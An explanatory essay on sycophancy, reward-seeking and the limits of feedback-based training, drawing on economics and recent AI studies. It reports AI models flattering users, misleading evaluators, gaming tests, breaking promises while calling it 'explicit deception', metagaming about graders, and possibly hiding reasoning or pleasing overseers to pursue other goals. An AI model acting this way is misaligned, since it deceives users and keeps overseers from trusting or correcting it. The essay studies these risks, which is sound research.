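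One of their examples concerns an evaluator who reviews computer code and misses a security vulnerability. A version with just two features, whether a program works and whether it has a vulnerability, is enough to show the result:

| | What it contains | What the evaluator believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program A** | Works, has a vulnerability | Works | 1 |
| **Program B** | Works, has a vulnerability | Works, has a vulnerability | −9 |

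Suppose the learner has only program A's score of 1. Since the evaluator saw only that the program worked, the weight on working must be 1. The weight on vulnerabilities could be anything. At −10 the true value of program A would be −9, and at +10 it would be 11, but the evaluator would score it 1 either way. Scores for more programs with vulnerabilities that the evaluator misses would not help.

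The evaluator noticed the vulnerability in program B, so the two weights must add up to −9, which makes the weight on vulnerabilities −10. The learner can now correct program A's score from 1 to −9, even though the evaluator never found out about the mistake. A learner that assumed the evaluator sees everything would have contradictory scores for two programs with the same features.

Lang and Forré's general result states exactly what the scores leave open:

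ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V).

E turns a set of weights into the scores the evaluator would give. Its kernel, ker(E), contains every change to the weights that leaves all the scores the same. V contains every set of weights the learner considers possible, and Λ turns weights into true values. The ambiguity is therefore every difference in true value between possible sets of weights that give the same scores. With program A alone, it includes any change to the value of vulnerable programs. With program B added, only a change of zero leaves both scores the same, so the ambiguity disappears.

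Prior knowledge can replace some of the feedback by making V smaller. In another of their examples, a learner has to work out which stories a child called Alice will enjoy. It needs her scores for four stories to find her weights on four features. If it already knows that her weight on scariness is the exact opposite of her weight on moral lessons, it needs only three.

In practice, it is hard to know what the teacher believes. Suppose program A, which has a vulnerability, and a safe working program both scored 1. If the learner wrongly assumes that the teacher saw the vulnerability, it will conclude that vulnerabilities are harmless. Lang and Forré prove that the learner doesn't need an exact model of the teacher's beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of true values and scores that the exact model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They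 propose building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but their work is purely theoretical and they have not tested it.

A learner's model of its evaluator does not determine what the learner will do with it. A learner that knows which vulnerabilities the evaluator overlooks can predict that program A will score 1 and program B −9. It will reject both programs if it is trying to produce good code, but submit program A if it is trying to get a high score.

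## What an approval proves when the work was chosen to win it

If a learner submits a program because it expects the teacher to miss a vulnerability in it, the teacher's approval does not show that the code is good. How much an approval proves depends on both how closely the teacher looked and how the learner chose what to submit.

### Approval as a test

An approval is evidence in the same way as a positive medical test. Its worth is the ratio

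P(approve | good) / P(approve | bad).

By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that the work is good by the probability that good work is approved divided by the probability that bad work is approved. If the two probabilities are equal, the approval doesn't change the odds.

Suppose a learner writes 100 drafts, of which 60 are good. The teacher approves 90% of the good drafts and 20% of the bad ones, so 54 good drafts and 8 bad ones pass. A good draft is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a bad one, so approval raises the odds that a draft is good from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 6.75 (54 to 8), or a probability of 0.87.

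Suppose the learner can predict exactly which drafts the teacher will approve, and shows only those 62. They are still 87% good, but the teacher now approves every draft shown, good or bad, so an approval adds no evidence that a draft is good. The approval rate has risen from 62% to 100%, although the learner writes no better than before. Someone who knows that the learner screens its drafts, and so starts from 87%, might mistakenly multiply the odds by 4.5 a second time and arrive at 97%.

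The learner could also rework its drafts until they pass. Suppose this changes how the drafts look but not whether they are good, and the teacher ends up approving all 60 good drafts and 36 of the 40 bad ones. Then 62.5% of the approved drafts are good, barely more than the 60% of all drafts that are good.

| | Drafts approved | Share of approved drafts that are good | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher sees every draft** | 62 of 100 | 87% | 4.5 |
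| **Learner shows only drafts it knows will pass** | 62 of 62 | 87% | 1 |
| **Learner reworks drafts until they pass** | 96 of 100 | 62.5% | 1.11 |

The teacher's verdict on a draft carried 0.39 bits of information about the draft's quality before the reworking, and 0.05 bits afterwards. A teacher who does not know about the reworking will still think that 87% of the approved drafts are good.

A refusal, by contrast, is now stronger evidence that a draft is bad. The teacher originally refused 38 drafts, six of which were good. After the reworking, it refuses only four, all of them bad.

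Reworking a draft does no harm if it removes the flaws the teacher would have objected to. A learner that expects the teacher to reject an unsupported claim can find support for the claim or state it more confidently. Either may win approval, but only finding support improves the draft.

### The worker who guesses the manager's opinion

Economists have studied this problem in firms. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that workers can have a reason to echo their supervisor simply because the firm needs to reward effort and can judge it only through the supervisor.

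The economist Robin Hanson summarises the model in *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. A manager needs to know some number X, such as the best value for a design parameter, and has a rough estimate of it, B. A worker can get a better estimate, S, by working hard. If nobody will ever find out X, the manager can reward effort only by paying the worker according to how close the worker's report is to B.

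This works as long as the worker knows nothing about B. The worker's best guess of the manager's estimate is then also their best guess of the truth, so they report S. Harder work brings S closer to X, and therefore closer to B on average.

The trouble starts when the worker gets a hint, Z, about what the manager thinks. A simple version of the model shows how far this shifts the report. Let S and B each equal X plus an independent, normally distributed error, with variances s² and b². The hint equals B plus a further error with variance z², and the worker knows nothing else about X. Then

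best estimate of X = S + (Z − S) × s² / (s² + b² + z²)

best guess of B = S + (Z − S) × (s² + b²) / (s² + b² + z²).

The first line gives the hint its proper weight, since the manager's opinion is also evidence about X. The second line gives the report that earns the most. The difference between them is the yes-man's shift:

shift = (Z − S) × b² / (s² + b² + z²).

The shift grows as the hint becomes more accurate. It also grows as the manager's own estimate becomes less accurate, which is when the manager most needs an independent opinion.

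Let s² and z² be 1 and b² be 4. If the worker's own signal is 10 and the hint is 16, the best estimate of X is 11, but the worker reports 15. If the hint is exact, the worker reports B itself. Effort then doesn't affect the worker's pay, and the manager learns nothing.

A manager who knows the worker's formula still cannot fully undo the flattery. With these numbers, the manager can subtract B's share from the report, but what remains is S plus five times the error in the hint. Combining this with B gives an estimate with a variance of about 3.5. The manager's own estimate had a variance of 4, and an honest report of S would have reduced it to 0.8. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better if it drops incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest.

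Hanson points out that a manager in this position should hide B until the report is in and keep workers from comparing notes. But real managers of yes-men usually announce their opinions. Hanson suggests that they may want to show dominance, or that their own bosses take disagreement between a manager and the staff as a sign of incompetence. A manager with such a boss gains by making the desired answer known while appearing to welcome dissent.

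People also conform when the opinion has nothing to do with the job. In *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012) ran a laboratory experiment in which three workers performed a task and a manager chose who got the highest payoff. The manager could see each worker's performance and opinions on art and public policy. After learning the manager's opinions, most workers who could revise their own did so, and those who had performed worse moved further. Workers conformed less when chance decided the payoffs, so most of the conformity was strategic. Managers still rewarded agreement when they knew that workers could have adjusted their opinions, but they rightly rewarded it less.

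Chatbot users often reveal B by including their opinion in the request ("I wrote this poem, what do you think?"). A system with a good user model, perhaps built from its memory of earlier conversations, has an accurate hint even when the user doesn't give one.

### What raters reward

A sycophantic language model shifts its answers much as a yes-man does, and researchers at first looked for the cause in human ratings. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers.

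"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examines what raters rewarded in 15,000 pairs of replies from a public preference dataset. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, and a model was fitted to predict the winner from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, but its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

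The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 popular misconceptions, each paired with a reply that endorsed it and one that corrected it. The model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, much like a draft that a learner had reworked until it passed.

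Agreement is sometimes appropriate, because the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement before they measured what raters preferred. They examined three datasets, including one used by Sharma and colleagues, in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and 1.5 points in a dataset from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but the exceptions depended on who was rating. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the five-country dataset.

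Training with a weak drift penalty exaggerates raters' preferences, so a small preference can become a strong tendency in the model. Excluding ties, raters in the first dataset chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, a model that began by giving agreeable and blunt replies equally often would end up giving the agreeable one 97% of the time, if the two were otherwise equally good. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification for a system that picks the best-scoring of N replies, where increasing N pushes the selection further toward extreme high rewards.

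Actual training runs do not show such a large effect. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models. Their three benchmarks test whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions 80% of the time before preference training, 82% after it, and 94% after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

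These results show that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, and in these models probably not the main one. They are weaker evidence about heavy optimisation against a reward model, because these developers trained directly on recorded comparisons. The example answers may also pass on habits from other chatbots, since developers often use existing models to write them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also notes that SycEval, one of the benchmarks, varies the timing and strength of the user's objection together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

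### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on its users' approval and then relied on their approval to check the result. It released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

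OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. The results looked good, as did the automated tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and began withdrawing it on April 28.

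The user trial had the same weakness as approval of reworked drafts. The model's training had rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so it could be expected to score well on them whether or not it had become more useful. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer, but they were better evidence because the training had not targeted them. OpenAI has since said it will block a release based on such impressions even when the user trial looks good.

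### Keeping one's opinion out of the question

Hanson's advice to managers also seems to work on language models. *SWAY* (2026) measures how much a model's verdict follows the user's stance, and a higher score means more sycophancy. On posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, Claude Sonnet scored 0.20 when users stated their view with medium firmness and 0.04 when they put it as a question. Llama's score fell from 0.64 to 0.31 and Mistral's only from 0.68 to 0.52, so a question may still reveal enough of the user's view for a model to follow it.

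An instruction can help too. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), assistants gave more favourable feedback on work that users said they liked, but this happened much less often with an assistant that had an objective persona than with the others.

It is less clear whether more capable models resist better. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested models on medical questions and corrected for erratic answer changes, which can look like sycophancy. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave in less. But *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), which added wrong suggestions to probability problems, found only a weak link between reasoning ability and resistance. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best without suggestions, yet became highly vulnerable when a wrong answer came with a plausible justification.

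### Wrong answers that look right

A learner can also win approval for bad work by making its errors harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with paid evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One group had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text, and the other had ten minutes to judge a program. Each group saw work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

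Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly improved correctness. The share of wrong work that they accepted, which is the bottom half of the approval ratio, rose in all three experiments:

| | Wrong work accepted before RLHF | Wrong work accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions, reward model for this task** | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Questions, general reward model** | 46.7% | 70.2% |
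| **Programming** | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, the reward depended only on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't putting in less effort.

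The figures are open to serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to exploitation. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original study is therefore better evidence of what a badly flawed reward can produce than of what ordinary RLHF does.

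### When predicted approval keeps rising

In RLHF, the learner is usually trained to raise a reward model's prediction of approval rather than the approval itself. At first, replies with higher predicted scores are better. If training continues, the predicted score keeps rising while the true score levels off and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the expense of human raters, they used a large "gold" reward model as the teacher. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against one of these, and checked the resulting replies with the gold model.

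They measured optimisation by how far the language model's replies had drifted from their starting distribution. The usual measure of this drift is the KL divergence, and d is its square root. For a system that writes n replies and submits the one with the highest predicted score, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The gold score then followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning, the curve was R(d) = d(α − β log d). The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is not the drift penalty. In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β describes the later decline.

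If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the first curve gives a gold score of 0.83 when the system picks the best of 10 replies. The gold score peaks at 1 with about 150 replies and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, even though the chosen reply's predicted score keeps rising.

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the predicted score is the true score plus independent noise with the same variance, the true score still rises by half the predicted gain. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

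In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. A penalty on drift did not improve the trade-off in these experiments, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Collecting fresh comparisons should help more. If developers retrain the reward model at k evenly spaced points, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra βd log k, although Gao and colleagues did not test this.

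*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reduced overoptimization by combining several reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, so overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true score grows roughly as

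√min(log M, K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and give the learner no information about the rest. If reply quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M replies exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as √log M. Once K exceeds about log M, the learner has no more information about the teacher to use, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained about 95–99% of the variation in the peak score. Growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

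The "true" score in these experiments is the gold model's score, so it represents the teacher's actual approval rather than the quality of the work. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out cases where raters themselves choose something that only appears to be what they want. More comparisons would not solve that problem. If a reward model predicted the teacher perfectly, it would never overestimate a draft's chance of approval, but the learner could also use it to identify exactly which bad drafts the teacher would accept.

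## Whether training can correct a system that foresees its grader

If a learner submits bad work that it knows its teacher will accept, its developers will want to train the habit out of it. How well this works depends on the corrective power of their feedback, meaning how much the feedback would change the learner's behavior and its reasons for it if the learner were wrong. A learner that predicts its grader's answers well enough can reduce this power to zero.

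### How a reward changes a system

Training algorithms usually respond to the difference between a reward and an average, rather than to the reward itself. *Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated creature that learns to steer toward light. Its wiring changes slightly at random before each try. If the try goes better than earlier ones, the wiring shifts in the direction of that change.

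A common version for language models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, the grader scores them, and each output gets a push:

push = reward − average reward of the group.

A positive push makes the output more likely in future, and a negative push makes it less likely. (GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the pushes but not their direction.)

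Suppose an assistant writes four programs for the same request, and the grader gives 1 to a program that passes its tests and 0 to one that fails. If three pass and one fails, the average reward is 0.75, so training pushes the assistant toward each passing program with a weight of +0.25 and away from the failing one with a weight of −0.75. If all four pass, every weight is zero, so the assistant remains as likely as before to write programs with a security hole that the tests don't cover, even if some of the four have one.

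If each program passes with probability q, independently of the others, all four programs in a group get the same reward with probability q⁴ + (1 − q)⁴. This is 12.5% when q is 0.5, 32% when q is 0.75, and 96% when q is 0.99. As a system gets better at satisfying its grader, fewer groups change it, and once it always satisfies the grader, none do. This is fine if the system writes good programs, but training would also stop changing a system that passed only because it knew what the tests check.

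Some training methods use a second network to predict the average reward for a prompt, then subtract that prediction from every reward. This way of predicting the grader's verdict is harmless, since it makes training less erratic without changing what it favours. If b is the predicted average and pᵢ is the probability of output i, the subtraction changes the expected update by −b times the gradient of Σpᵢ, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

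The effect is different if the learner predicts the reward for each possible output and submits the one with the highest, like the learner that showed only the drafts it predicted would pass. When its predictions are right, every submission earns a reward of 1, so the grader never gives a low reward that could change the learner's behavior.

### What else a reward strengthens

A push on an output also strengthens whatever habits produced it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

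change in the share of outputs with a trait = η × covariance(trait, reward),

where η is the size of the training step.

In the example with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, suppose the assistant wrote two of the passing programs by working out what the tests check, and the other two programs, one passing and one failing, by working out what the user needs. The covariance between reasoning about the tests and the reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125. With η at 0.4, the share of outputs produced by reasoning about the tests rises from 50% to 55%, although the grader saw only the programs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes a toy experiment with the same pattern. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a second trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated.

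The covariance is zero if all the rewards are equal, if every output has the trait, or if none does. So if the assistant always reasons about the tests, rewards cannot make this reasoning rarer by favouring some outputs over others, even when some programs fail. Rewards can still make its predictions about the tests more accurate. This result may not hold exactly in real networks, because training on one output can have side effects on others.

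### Two reporters that give the same answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, makes a more general argument about feedback on outputs. In its main example, a vault protects a diamond, and an AI system called the predictor has learned to predict what the vault's cameras will show. The developers train a second system, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal activations to answer questions about the vault, such as whether the diamond is still there.

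At least two kinds of reporter would do well in training. One gives the answer that is true according to the predictor's information. The other predicts what a person who saw the camera footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Reporter of the truth | Reporter of human belief | Human's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
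| **Open theft** | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| **Theft behind a fake image** | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contains only the first two cases, both reporters give the same answers and so earn the same rewards from any grader that scores answers, however accurate it is. If the data also contains the third case, labeled with the human's mistaken answer, the second reporter earns a higher reward than the truthful one.

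The argument resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that a person's values cannot be inferred from their choices alone, except that here people are trying to work out what the machine is doing. The argument doesn't show that training will produce the wrong reporter. That depends on which reporter a network learns more easily, which several proposed remedies try to influence.

Developers could give the people who label the data more cameras or AI assistance to help them catch the fake image. But the second reporter could then learn to predict what these better-informed people would believe, and would still mislead them about any tampering they missed. Developers could also favour simpler reporters, hoping that modelling a person is more complicated than answering directly. But the truthful reporter has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, and this translation may become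 more complicated as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while the model of a person stays the same size. Favouring reporters that need less computation has a similar weakness, because translation could take longer than imitating a person.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a remedy if they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. None of their proposals met this strict standard, though some might work in practice. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues obtained more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used simple probes to look for the right answers in the models' activations. The best probes recovered 89% of the accuracy lost to the false answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probes. But the researchers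 had planted the errors and knew the correct answers, while developers would most need such a probe for questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The same ambiguity arises with real language models. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what it thinks the grader rewards will behave alike as long as those two aims agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which these beliefs affect the model's behaviour. A model can earn high rewards without reward-seeking in this sense if it has learned habits that score well.

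They make two copies of a model and train them on synthetic documents, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers. One copy's documents imply that OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents imply the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the measure is

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the user prefers them.

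If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap.

Each copy needs beliefs about both parties. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues taught models only one party's preference, and the models assumed that other parties shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership endorsed the law. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might not believe the statements or might recognise a test. The documents never described how AI models behave, since the copies might have imitated the description.

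To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this partly to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

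### Promises made by o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from different stages of a run that trained capabilities and included no safety training.

In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to complete its programming task. One copy of each checkpoint had learned, from documents, that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse.

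| | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early checkpoint** | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| **Late checkpoint** | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at a rate close to 87%, so the documents did not teach it to do so. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. It could keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A safety test that led it to expect a reward for honesty might have recorded only the 9% rate of broken promises.

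In one run, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, made the promise, and used the tool anyway, which it described as "explicit deception". In a second test, which puts the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

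The rise extended beyond honesty to coding style. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the late checkpoint followed the grader's style preferences more than the early one did, whether they conflicted with the user, the leadership or a fictional European law. When two of those other parties disagreed with each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so the training had not simply made the model more responsive to anyone's preferences. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

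Training that rewarded cheating had a stronger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the gpt-oss-120b version, but only from 2 to 15 for the Kimi K2.5 version. This matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned to satisfy graders in general, as well as to edit tests.

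### How far to trust the measurement

The evidence that reward-seeking rises during ordinary training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If the method finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the model may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have had their intended effect.

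*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, was the first attempt to replicate the o3 result. It applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced the effect, in which case the o3 result does not extend to every such run, but a problem with the set-up could also explain the failed replication.

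Training on the documents might also change a model in unintended ways, or one party's documents might be more believable than another's. A difference in believability could bias the size of a gap, but it could not easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints learned the documents better, or recalled more of them because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the growth.

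The measurement may fail on more capable models. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflict between grader and user in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Beliefs learned from documents are harder to recognise as part of a test, but a model that noticed someone had altered its beliefs could hide its preferences in the same way.

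### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A habit such as editing a certain test file helps on only some tasks, while working out what the grader will reward can help on all of them. Suppose training takes 100 steps, split evenly among ten kinds of task, and each step multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.1. A habit that helps on one kind of task grows 2.6-fold over its 10 steps, while a strategy that helps on every task grows nearly 14,000-fold over all 100. The general strategy would overtake the habit even if it started out 5,000 times rarer.

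*Physics of RL* studies this idea in a toy mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking always dominates by the end if training is diverse enough, but the rarer it is at the start, the more diversity is needed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers checked the framework on real training runs. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

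Developers cannot easily avoid this pressure by narrowing the training, because variety also makes a system useful on new tasks. The pressure also favours an honest effort to do what the user wants, as long as that effort scores equally well. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders reward something other than what the user wants.

### Whether later training removes it

Developers normally follow capabilities training with safety and alignment training. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined how this later training affected o3. They searched the model's written reasoning for metagaming, their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario the model has been given. Metagaming is different from reward-seeking, because a model that metagames may still ignore what the grader wants.

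Metagaming increased during o3's capabilities training, even on a test where the length of its reasoning stayed about the same. The reasoning included speculation about hidden tests, and increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging the model. On alignment tests, the share of runs whose reasoning mentioned that the model might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no tests of this kind.

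The later alignment training had mixed effects. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of runs. On a test where high scores would block the model's deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the test about falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%.

Corrective power involves changing both what a model does and its reasons for doing it. In this last result, the feedback clearly changed what the model did, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had adopted better reasons or had stopped writing the old ones down. They point out that a model can get through alignment training by slightly revising its expectations about what that training rewards.

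Developers could directly penalise a model's reasoning about graders, but the model might then learn to hide it. When a model still writes this reasoning down, Schoen and Nitishinskaya prefer to use it to check other detection methods.

Another option is to teach a model good principles before reinforcement learning can reward bad behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well such principles withstand later training. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Then they rewarded it for breaking the rules.

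In one experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests if they were worded as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model answered 82% of such requests harmfully, up from 8%. Models trained on the constitution reached 60% by then and roughly matched the original model after 120 steps. Rewarding them for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change, but they still reached 65%.

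The models retained the rule against harm. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules did not apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers. In a second experiment, with programming tasks that rewarded cheating, the models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. On one of the two programming benchmarks, automated monitors caught fewer of their cheats than of the original model's.

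The study used one small model and deliberately rewarded bad behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training does such damage. It shows that rewards can quickly change what a model does while the model still cites the principles it learned earlier. The earlier training still had some effect on simple text tasks unlike the programming environments, where the models with a constitution cheated about half as often as the original.

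Developers can also try to stop the reward from favouring bad motives. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that a behaviour such as passing the tests by any means is acceptable for this task, so a model that exploits the tests is doing what they allowed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this can help models with good motives score almost as well as those that care only about scoring. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy because the behaviour can still spread to situations where nobody permitted it.

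*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the same research group, begins with the question of whether reward-seekers are in fact harder to align. It says that the case for expecting difficulty is strongest for a model that pleases its overseers now to accomplish something else later. Such a model has a reason to pass any training that might otherwise change its goal. A model that seeks only high scores has no such plan, and might be easier to redirect by changing what earns them.

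### If the grader wanted what the developers want

If a grader rewarded exactly what the developers intended, a reward-seeker that understood the grader would do what they intended. On this view, developers should improve their graders and stop worrying about the system's motives.

Better graders help because they remove the rewards for cheating that strengthened reward-seeking in Redwood's models, and because their grades differ from the developers' judgment less often. For work that a good grader will check, a reward-seeker may be as useful as a system with better motives.

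A reward-seeker acts on its beliefs about the grader, and these can be wrong even if the grader is perfect. Højmark and colleagues altered how often o3 broke promises without changing any real grader. In another example, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Anyone who can get such text into a reward-seeker's input may be able to redirect its behavior.

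Another difficulty arises when the model expects no grading. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work, that even with a perfect grader, a model could behave badly where grading is absent or no longer influences it. If the model predicts the same reward for every action, something other than predicted reward must determine what it does. This might be a harmless habit left over from training. But if the model had been pleasing its graders for the sake of another goal, it would now be free to pursue that goal.

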